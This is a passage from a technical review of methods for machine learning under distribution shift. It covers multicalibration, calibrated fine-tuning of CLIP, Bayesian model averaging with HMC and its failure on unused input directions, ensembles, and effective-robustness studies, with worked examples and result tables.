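Under concept shift, the same patient may have a different risk at the new hospital, and weights that depend only on the inputs cannot represent this. Wu and colleagues therefore let grouping functions depend on both the input and the label. The density ratio becomes p_new(x, y) / p_old(x, y), which can give more weight to ill patients than to healthy ones with the same test results.

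If H contains this ratio for every population of interest, and the multicalibration error is at most α, then in each of them

error of f ≤ lowest error of any g(f) + 2√α

where g is any function applied to the model's outputs. With α = 0.0001, recalibrating the model for a new population could lower its squared error by at most 0.02. The bound limits only what recalibration could add. A constant model also satisfies it if the disease is equally common everywhere, so the theorem gives no guarantee of accuracy under concept shift.

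When there is one ratio for each training domain, the condition is equivalent to invariance, the goal of invariant risk minimisation. Wald and colleagues proved an exact version of this for models calibrated in every domain. Wu and colleagues extend it to approximate calibration and to shifts that do not correspond to any labelled domain.

It may seem best to make H as large as possible, so as to cover every shift. For functions of the input alone, this is at least possible, because the true disease probabilities satisfy the condition for any h. Once h can depend on the label, there may be no useful model left. Take h(x, y) = y, which gives weight only to ill patients. If f is calibrated, then

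E[(Y − v) × Y | f(X) = v] = Var(Y | f(X) = v)

For group A, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It can be zero only if all patients with the same output have the same outcome, which means the model predicts every case perfectly. The corresponding shift is to a hospital where everyone is ill, where a model that gives group A a probability of 0.8 cannot be calibrated. Developers therefore have to decide which shifts to prepare for. Wu and colleagues show that a model that uses more features can be more accurate but is invariant to fewer shifts.

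### MC-Pseudolabel

The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm starts with a model trained in the usual way and sorts its predictions into bins. Suppose one bin contains all patients with a predicted risk of about 0.6. The algorithm fits a linear regression that predicts their outcomes from the estimated probability that each patient came from each hospital, given the patient's inputs and label. If the regression beats a constant prediction, a predicted risk of 0.6 corresponds to different actual risks at different hospitals. The algorithm then replaces the labels with the regression's predictions, called pseudolabels, and retrains the model on them. It repeats these steps until the regression no longer beats a constant prediction.

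In a synthetic test, the pseudolabels weakened the link between the label and a spurious feature, so the retrained model relied less on that feature. Wu and colleagues prove that the model is approximately multicalibrated if the algorithm stops, but they prove convergence only for Gaussian data. The final model may also have a higher training error than the first, because it stops using spurious features that were useful on the training data.

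They tested the algorithm on three regression tasks. The first is to predict income for people in occupations missing from the training data. The second is PovertyMap, where the two training domains are urban and rural areas and the score is the correlation in whichever domain has the lower correlation. The third is to predict a ship's power consumption at times and wind speeds different from those in training. The ship data have no domain labels, so the algorithm treats cases a simpler model gets badly wrong as a likely minority group. For income and ship power, the score is the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

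| Task | ERM | Best other method | MC-Pseudolabel | Trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, error | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.332 |
| Poverty, correlation | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ship power, error | 1.92 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.18 |

MC-Pseudolabel has the best score each time, but only the gain on income is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The standard errors are about 0.01 for income, 0.07 for poverty and 0.2 for ship power. On income, the method closes 38% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the test distribution, but on poverty it closes only 9%. The training domains for poverty represent the difference between urban and rural areas, while the test images come from other countries, so the family of groups may not have included the relevant shift.

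These scores come from settings chosen on data from the training domains. When Wu and colleagues instead chose them on data from the test distribution, CLOvE (Wald and colleagues' calibration penalty) matched MC-Pseudolabel on the poverty data, and another method slightly beat MC-Pseudolabel on the ship power data. Part of MC-Pseudolabel's advantage is therefore that it has no extra setting to tune, which helps when no data from the new domain is available.

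### One bound for accuracy and calibration

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, use ordinary calibration instead of multicalibration. They derive one upper bound for two quantities on OOD data, the calibration error and a measure related to classification error. For a yes-or-no label y and a model h, they prove that with high probability

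OOD calibration error ≤ B and E_OOD[(h(x) − y)²] + E_OOD[c(x)²] − 1 ≤ B

where B = in-distribution calibration error + d / σ_min + Δ + a sampling term

Here c(x) is the true rate of positive labels among inputs with the same output as x, and d is the number of features the model uses. σ_min is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is rescaled to a variance of 1. It is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. Δ is the lowest total calibration error that a single model could have across both distributions. The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows.

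The bound suggests that developers can improve OOD performance using only in-distribution data, by calibrating the model on that data and making its features more diverse. But the theorem assumes that the shift is a covariate shift, that each feature has the same distribution in both populations, that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, and that the model adds up separate functions of the features. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, features in real networks are not usually jointly Gaussian.

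The bound is also too loose to be informative. The average singular value of a covariance matrix with unit variances is 1, so the smallest, σ_min, is at most 1, and d / σ_min is at least d. With 500 features, B is therefore at least 500. Neither left-hand side can exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing, even with one feature. Oh and colleagues concede that it "seems quite loose" and rely on experiments to support it.

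Even a tight bound would not guarantee accuracy, because the second left-hand side is essentially calibration error again. In the earlier example, 30% of patients are ill and both models are calibrated. The average c² is 0.09 for the model that gives everyone 0.3 and 0.21 for the more accurate one. Adding each model's squared error (0.21 and 0.09, respectively) gives 0.30 for both, so the inequality does not distinguish between them.

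### Does calibration explain the gains?

The method, called CaRot, may work even if the theorem doesn't explain why. Oh and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a network that is pretrained on captioned images and can label new images by comparing them with text descriptions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but can make it less accurate on other data.

CaRot fine-tunes CLIP to match images with descriptions of their labels and adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the columns of the image encoder's last weight matrix to be orthogonal, which makes the features less redundant. The second is self-distillation, which discourages overconfidence by training the network to match a teacher's probabilities as well as the labels. The teacher is a second copy of the network that starts as the original CLIP, and its weights slowly move toward those of the network being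 trained.

The OOD figures below are averages over five datasets that include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual settings. FLYP is CaRot without its two extra terms, and Lipsum-FT is another robust fine-tuning method. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3 | 5.7 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
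| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 6.4 | 59.4 | 18.4 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 3.8 | 61.0 | 9.1 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 4.7 | 62.6 | 7.9 |

CaRot has the best OOD accuracy and almost restores the calibration that CLIP had before fine-tuning. But compared with FLYP, it added 2.7 points of accuracy with a larger version of CLIP and none with a ResNet-50, even though it improved OOD calibration on both.

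If in-distribution calibration caused these gains, other ways of improving calibration should help too. Oh and colleagues report several variants that can be compared to test this.

| Variant | ImageNet ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 6.4 | 59.4 | 18.4 |
| FLYP with orthogonality only | 6.5 | 59.5 | 18.0 |
| FLYP with self-distillation only | 5.2 | 62.3 | 7.7 |
| CaRot | 4.7 | 62.6 | 7.9 |
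| CaRot with label smoothing instead of self-distillation | 4.8 | 59.6 | 12.6 |
| CaRot with stronger self-distillation | 6.3 | 62.5 | 7.8 |
| CaRot with temperature scaling | 4.0 | 62.6 | 9.3 |
| FLYP with weights averaged with the original CLIP | 7.7 | 63.4 | 15.3 |

Self-distillation produces nearly all of the improvement. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, gives almost the same calibration on ImageNet but raises OOD accuracy by only 0.1 points over the version with orthogonality alone. With stronger self-distillation, calibration on ImageNet is about as poor as FLYP's, yet OOD accuracy is 3 points higher. Weight averaging worsens calibration on ImageNet but gives the best OOD accuracy in the table.

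In-distribution calibration therefore can't be the main cause of the higher accuracy. More likely, self-distillation and weight averaging help by keeping the network close to the original CLIP, which learned from far more varied images. In-distribution calibration is also a poor guide to OOD calibration here, since temperature scaling improves CaRot's ECE on ImageNet but worsens it on the other datasets. The ImageNet results have no error bars, but a 3-point difference is probably too large to be chance.

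### No guarantee without an assumption

Groups A and B also show why every such theorem needs an assumption linking the old and new populations. Two possible new hospitals could have the same mix of the two groups but different rates of illness. At the first, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, as before. At the second, the rates are reversed. The old data are the same in both cases, so a developer would train the same model. If it calls group A ill and group B healthy, it is right 80% of the time at the first hospital and 20% at the second. For any model, the two accuracies sum to 100%, so no method can guarantee better than chance at both. Unlabelled data from the new hospital would not help, because the patients look the same either way.

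Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound that makes this dependence explicit:

new error ≤ old error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy measures how much the input distributions differ, and λ is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that any one classifier in a chosen family can achieve. Suppose the groups are equally large at all the hospitals, so the discrepancy is zero. If the disease rates stay the same, λ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the classifier that calls group A ill has a bound of 0.6. If the rates are reversed, λ is 1 and the bound is useless.

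Stavropoulos proves that the bound for a multiaccurate model does not include the old error, which lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.4 when the rates stay the same. One such model randomly calls each patient ill with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Its actual error is 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary classifier, so the model with the lower bound makes more mistakes in this case.

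The new bound still contains λ. This term is unavoidable in the worst case, and developers generally can't estimate it without labels from the new population. Estimating the discrepancy requires unlabelled data from that population, which developers also lack in domain generalisation.

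## Does averaging over many plausible models help under shift?

The methods covered so far train one model and try to make it work under distribution shift. But many settings of a network's parameters may fit the training data about equally well, and Bayesian methods average the predictions of all the plausible settings.

According to Seligmann and colleagues, averaging over many plausible models should help under shift because models that fit the training data agree on familiar inputs but tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The averaged prediction is therefore less confident where the data give little guidance. Averaging may also improve accuracy, because the prediction no longer depends on the quirks of a single network.

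### Posterior, MAP and model average

Let w stand for a network's parameters and D for the training data. The prior p(w) says how probable each setting is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with those parameters gives to the true training labels. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

where p(D) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training looks for the single most probable setting:

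w_MAP = argmax over w of [ log p(D | w) + log p(w) ]

A common prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance α². For each weight, log p(w) is then −w² / (2α²) plus a constant, which is the usual penalty on large weights. MAP is therefore ordinary training (ERM) with such a penalty. The Bayesian model average uses every setting, weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) × p(w | D) dw

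Suppose only three settings fit the tumour data, with posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. On a patch from a familiar hospital, they give tumour probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. MAP uses only the first setting and gives 0.95, while the average is 0.92. On a patch with a strange stain, the three settings give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. MAP still gives 0.9, but the average is 0.48, so averaging changes the prediction to healthy, with very little confidence.

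When plausible models disagree, it is reasonable for their average to be less confident. If averaging changes the answer, the new answer is an improvement only if the majority is right. Averaging helps accuracy when the models make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but not when most of them make the same mistake or give answers close to random.

### A more exact average can do worse

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it. One of the most faithful is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples each region of parameter space roughly in proportion to its posterior probability and averages the predictions of the sampled networks. Even for small networks, this takes hours on eight graphics processors.

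Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that HMC can be much less robust than MAP. They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object. On ordinary test photos, an HMC average of ResNet-20 networks was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a MAP network. On heavily pixelated photos, which people can still recognise, the HMC average was 44% accurate and the MAP network was 69% accurate.

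The HMC average also did worse than MAP when the data source changed. For small convolutional networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on SVHN's photos of house numbers, it scored almost 20 points lower. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and STL-10, another photo collection, as the test set, HMC beat MAP but not a deep ensemble, which averages separately trained MAP networks.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for fully connected networks trained on MNIST. It includes mean-field variational inference, an approximation that takes less computation and gives each weight an independent Gaussian.

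| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

HMC comes last on every kind of altered digit except the striped ones, where it narrowly beats MAP. The methods perform almost equally on clean digits, so testing on those alone would not have revealed HMC's weakness on altered ones.

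### The pixel that is always black

Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the problem to weights that the training data don't determine. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so it contributes nothing to the sum, whatever its weight.

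Every value of w therefore fits the training data equally well, so the posterior for w is the same as its prior. For MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, so each network in the average has its own random weight for this pixel, often around 0.1 or −0.1.

These random weights have no effect while the pixel's brightness is zero. Suppose noise in a test image raises 100 such pixels to a brightness of 1. Together they add a random amount to the neuron's sum, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. If the digit itself contributes 0.8, the sum is between about −1.2 and 2.8 in most of the networks. The neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, which happens in 21% of the networks.

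Averaging over many neural networks does not cancel this noise, because the neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. This raises its average output from 0.8 to 0.92. Another neuron, whose sum of −0.8 should make it output zero, now outputs 0.12 on average. Later layers receive many such errors at once. If the pixels are bright enough, their random weights can decide a network's answer regardless of the digit. In a linear model the noise would cancel, because the random amounts average zero. The average prediction would then equal MAP's but have more uncertainty, which is how a Bayesian method ought to respond to a strange input.

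MAP avoids this problem because a Gaussian prior is highest at zero. The weight doesn't affect the fit to the training data, so the penalty pushes it to zero, and the pixel has no effect on the MAP network's output when it lights up. Even without a penalty, the weight stays at its starting value, which is usually small. The MAP network has learned nothing about bright pixels at the edge, but ignoring them happens to work well when they are noise.

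Black pixels are the simplest case of this problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every training image. Only the sum of their weights then affects the loss, so weights of 0.1 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.3 and −0.1. If noise lights only the first pixel, that pixel contributes 0.1 in one network and 0.3 in the other. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training images.

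Researchers tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits along directions, meaning combinations of pixels that change together. Noise along the 50 directions in which training images vary least harmed the HMC average but hardly affected the single MAP model. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

The mechanism also explains why approximations that take less compute often do better. Some are robust partly because they approximate the posterior badly. Deep ensembles consist of MAP networks, so they also tend to ignore unused directions. Mean-field inference treats weights as independent, so it can't fully represent a posterior that fixes the sum of two weights and leaves their difference free. It still has the black-pixel problem, because that problem involves only one weight at a time.

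### Priors that repair some of the damage

If undetermined weights keep their prior, a better prior should help. Izmailov and colleagues propose one called EmpCov for the weights of the first layer:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions in which the inputs vary and has a variance of only ε in directions in which they never vary. With ε = 0.0001, a black pixel's weight would have a standard deviation of 0.01. The 100 lit pixels in the example would then move the neuron's sum by about 0.1 instead of 1.

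EmpCov made HMC competitive with deep ensembles for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional ones on CIFAR-10. For convolutional networks on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it barely helped with fog or changed brightness, which make the whole image lighter. If every pixel rises by c, a convolutional filter's output rises by c times the sum of its weights, which can switch many neurons on or off. Another prior, SumFilter, keeps that sum near zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and changed brightness, but not under Gaussian noise.

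Each prior therefore protects against a kind of change that someone anticipated. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that their priors do not fully solve the problem. For example, HMC with EmpCov still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 photos with altered contrast.

Averaging did better against a spurious correlation. Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that revealed the label to the training digits, but left them out at test time. A convolutional MAP network scored 48.6%, the HMC average 64.3% and a deep ensemble 73.0%. The EmpCov prior made almost no difference, at 64.4%, because the misleading pixels vary a lot in the training data and the prior therefore allows them large weights.

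### Less accurate but better calibrated

A model with poor accuracy can still be well calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues compared HMC with several approximations on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20 networks. One approximation, SWAG, records a network's parameters at intervals late in training, fits a Gaussian to them and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. MultiSWAG averages several separately trained SWAG models. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in percentage points. A positive gap means that confidence exceeds accuracy, so the model is overconfident.

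| Method | Accuracy, clean | Gap, clean | Accuracy, worst corruption | Gap, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 92.5 | +4.5 | 68.9 | +21.7 |
| HMC | 90.3 | −6.8 | 59.2 | +5.4 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | −4.2 | 69.6 | +1.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | −0.3 | 73.3 | +7.5 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0 | −9.9 | 72.8 | −8.2 |

On the corrupted photos, HMC is almost 10 points less accurate than MAP, but its confidence is much closer to its accuracy. Whether HMC is more robust than MAP therefore depends on whether robustness means accuracy or calibration under shift.

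Part of HMC's advantage is that it starts out underconfident on clean photos, so its confidence must rise further relative to its accuracy before it becomes overconfident. From clean to heavily corrupted photos, the gap between confidence and accuracy shifts by about 12 points for HMC and 17 for MAP. For SWAG it shifts by only 5 points, with no loss of accuracy compared with MAP. MultiSWAG's gap shifts even less, but it is underconfident throughout.

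HMC's 5-point lead on clean photos has also disappeared. Izmailov and colleagues trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) because it does not fit easily into the Bayesian framework. Seligmann and colleagues used a much stronger MAP network, so the earlier lead depended on a weak baseline. They also note that critics doubt whether the HMC samples represent the true posterior, because separate HMC runs gave different predictions.

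### Six real shifts

Corrupted photos are artificial, so Seligmann and colleagues also tested Bayesian methods on six WILDS datasets. They left out the Camelyon17 tumour patches because of the problem with batch normalisation. None of the methods used domain labels, and all the networks except those for PovertyMap started from pretrained models.

Four of the datasets have come up already: PovertyMap, iWildCam, FMoW and CivilComments. In RxRx1, models use images from new experimental batches to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received. In Amazon, they predict star ratings from the text of new reviewers' reviews, and the score is the 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers.

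The next table gives each task's main score on OOD data. The score is a correlation for PovertyMap, macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over species) for iWildCam and accuracy for the other tasks. All scores except the correlation are in per cent. Bayes By Backprop (BBB) is a form of mean-field inference that learns a mean and a width for each weight. Seligmann and colleagues applied it only to the last layers, except on PovertyMap.

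| Task | MAP | SWAG | BBB | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| iWildCam | 28.0 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.0 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| RxRx1 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0 | 44.8 | 53.7 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| Amazon | 45.3 | 43.6 | 52.7 | 45.3 | 44.3 |

The corresponding calibration errors (ECE, in percentage points) for the five classification tasks were:

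| Task | MAP | SWAG | BBB | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 14.0 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| FMoW, worst region | 52.6 | 50.1 | 44.8 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| RxRx1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 35.3 | 19.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 18.3 |
| Amazon | 6.7 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

On the three image classification tasks, a single Bayesian approximation usually adds little accuracy. Combining several SWAG models (MultiSWAG) adds 3 to 4 points and greatly reduces ECE. But a plain deep ensemble does nearly as well, so most of that benefit comes from combining separately trained networks. MultiSWAG clearly beats the ensemble only on iWildCam. On PovertyMap, the margins of error are about 0.07, so the scores don't show which method is better.

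Methods with lower calibration error were not always well calibrated or accurate. In FMoW's worst region, the deep ensemble had half the ECE of MAP, but its average confidence was still 61% when its accuracy was 34%. On RxRx1, BBB had the lowest ECE in the table but was less than half as accurate as MAP.

### Fine-tuning language models

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, for the two text tasks. There, deep ensembles had almost the same accuracy as single MAP networks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the members start so close to the same pretrained parameters that they end up in the same region of the posterior. Averaging nearly identical networks can't correct many mistakes. On the image tasks, ensembles helped even though their members also shared a pretrained starting point, so a shared start does not always prevent useful disagreement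 between members.

BBB was far more accurate than the other methods in the tables, beating MAP by 11.7 points on CivilComments and 7.4 on Amazon. But its calibration was no better than MAP's on CivilComments, and on Amazon it was much worse than MAP's and the worst of any method. SWAG had a lower ECE than MAP on Amazon but was slightly less accurate.

On CivilComments, SWAG cut ECE in the worst group from 35.3 to 19.7 points by being less confident than MAP. But it was also less confident about other comments, where MAP's confidence had been nearly right, so ECE over all comments rose from 1.2 to 15.2 points.

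It is unclear whether BBB's accuracy comes from Bayesian averaging. Seligmann and colleagues checked whether BBB regularises less than MAP. Weakening MAP's penalty on large weights helped on CivilComments, but BBB remained ahead. Restricting SWAG to the last layers on Amazon did not reproduce the gain either. However, iVON, which uses the same type of posterior but a different optimiser, scored only 48.0% on CivilComments and 45.8% on Amazon. BBB's advantage may therefore come more from how it is trained than from the posterior it represents.

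BBB also improves accuracy when there is no shift. Compared with MAP on Amazon, it raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.0% for familiar reviewers and from 65.5% to 69.5% for new ones. It loses slightly more accuracy than MAP when the reviewers change. DistilBERT is also much smaller than today's large models, so these results are weak evidence about how those models would behave.

### Bayesian methods for several domains

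None of these methods uses the fact that training data may come from several domains. In *A Bit More Bayesian*, Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) combine Bayesian averaging with a penalty for treating domains differently. They replace each weight in a network's last two layers with a Gaussian distribution. At each training step, they choose one training domain to stand in for the unseen one. The penalty compares the network's output for an image from that domain with its outputs for images of the same class from the other training domains.

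The penalty measures the difference between two outputs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network has to choose between dog and horse, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a dog and 0.6 for a sketch of one, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.23

It would be zero if the two probabilities were equal. A similar penalty in the layer below compares distributions of features. On PACS, with ResNet-18, Xiao and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately:

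| Last two layers | Average accuracy on the unseen style, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 |
| Bayesian | 83.5 |
| Ordinary, with domain penalty | 83.4 |
| Bayesian, with domain penalty | 85.5 |

Each ingredient alone adds about 3 points, and together they add about 5. The combined method also raised accuracy on Office-Home from 62.6% to 66.4%. On images of clothing rotated to angles outside the training range, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 83.5%, while at angles within the range it rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

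These gains look more like evidence for robustness than BBB's gains on Amazon do, but they may not come from averaging. Random weights add noise to the network's features during training, much as DSU does, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this noise from the effect of averaging at test time. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. Keeping the early layers ordinary also avoids random weights on unused pixels, although Izmailov and colleagues warn that neurons inactive throughout training can cause the same problem deeper in a network.

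In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) use a posterior to repair invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain. They prove that IRM stops working when a network memorises its training data. If the loss is already zero in every domain, no other classifier could do better, so the network satisfies IRM's condition whatever features it uses. In one experiment on ColoredMNIST, an ordinary network's IRM penalty fell almost to zero during training, but changing the spurious feature could still alter its predictions on 60% to 70% of the test images.

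Their method, BIRM, estimates one posterior for the classifier from all the domains together and another from each domain alone. It penalises features for which a domain's own posterior predicts that domain's labels better than the shared one:

penalty for domain e = E_own[log p(Dₑ | w)] − E_shared[log p(Dₑ | w)]

In the two-bit example, colour is right 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. With plenty of data, a classifier that uses colour would be 90% or 80% confident if fitted to one domain, and 85% confident if fitted to both. The penalties for colour are 0.011 and 0.009 per image. Shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so its penalty is zero. Colour still fits the training data better, so the method selects shape only if the penalty is multiplied by about 14 or more.

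With little data, the single best classifier for a domain partly fits noise, while a posterior stays spread over many classifiers. This should make comparisons between domains more reliable. Lin and colleagues report that BIRM clearly beat earlier IRM methods on four datasets. BIRM did not beat ERM in Yoshida and Naganuma's experiments, but they had deliberately kept the methods' accuracies similar. They also note that no IRM variant has generally beaten well-tuned ERM.

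A posterior can also describe uncertainty about which features are stable. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat the set of invariant features as unknown and infer it from data across several domains. This uncertainty matters most when there are few domains, as in the earlier example where data from two hospitals were not enough to identify a spurious feature.

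## What do ensembles add, and does calibrating their members matter?

Seligmann and colleagues found that a deep ensemble was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than a single network on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photos and 1.9 points more accurate on clean ones. The ensemble may therefore do better under shift simply because it is a better model overall. To test this, researchers need to compare it on the shifted data with an ordinary model that has the same in-distribution accuracy.

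### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated this for ImageNet. They tested 204 classifiers and fitted a curve β to the standard ones, which people had trained on ImageNet without trying to make them robust. For an in-distribution accuracy x, β(x) is the accuracy that a standard model would typically have on the shifted data. Then

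effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

The curve is close to a straight line on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. One such scale is the probit, which converts an accuracy into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line relating standard models' accuracy before and after the shift multiplies every probit by 0.7. A standard model that starts at 80% should then fall to 72.2%, and one that starts at 90% to 81.5%. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual accuracy under shift and the accuracy expected from this line, so it is +2.8 points for the first model and −5.5 points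 for the second.

The model that starts at 90% is still the better choice because it is more accurate on both datasets. Effective robustness can rise while accuracy falls. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool them) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s.

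The ensemble in the CIFAR-10 experiment gains 0.15 on clean photos and 0.13 on corrupted ones on the probit scale, so its larger percentage-point gain on corrupted photos isn't evidence of extra robustness.

### How straight is the line?

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. In the next table, R² is the share of variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

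| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photos gathered in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another photo collection | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photos gathered in the same way | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
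| CIFAR-10 | Photos with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For CIFAR-10, changing the network size, training length or amount of training data moved models only along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to OOD accuracy. The same seems to hold for larger networks on newer tests. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger networks had higher OOD accuracy, but their higher in-distribution accuracy explained the improvement.

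Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line is straight. They consider a linear classifier that separates two classes with Gaussian features. The probit of its accuracy is half the distance between the class means, measured along the classifier's direction, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They assume that a shift multiplies the distance by α and the standard deviation by γ, and moves the means in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's direction, so this movement hardly affects accuracy. The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's probit by about α/γ, which gives a straight line.

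The line can fail if the movement is not random. A shift that reverses a spurious feature harms only the classifiers that use it. A model pretrained on other data may have learned something about the shift and so lie above the line.

Training data is the main exception Taori and colleagues found. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 image categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million photos had slightly negative effective robustness. Variety seems to matter more than quantity. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), CLIP has high effective robustness, but adding data from the same distribution does not change a model's effective robustness.

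### When better models do worse

On the Camelyon17 tumour patches, models' accuracy at the new hospital has no linear relationship with their accuracy at the familiar ones. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a downward trend within this scatter. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. When they plotted all ten networks together after a fixed number of passes, the trend disappeared, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five other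 datasets, including Waterbirds.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that mislabelled training data can also reverse the trend, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This can happen when models memorise the wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features. More training data can then make the problem worse, because it adds more wrong labels to memorise.

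Even when OOD accuracy rises steadily with in-distribution accuracy, the overall trend can hide failures. Suppose one model replaces another at a new hospital, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on half the patients but falls from 70% to 66% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 75% to 78%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test data. An MIT EECS article about this work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives a chest X-ray example in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A search like this will pick out some images by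 chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for such large subsets.

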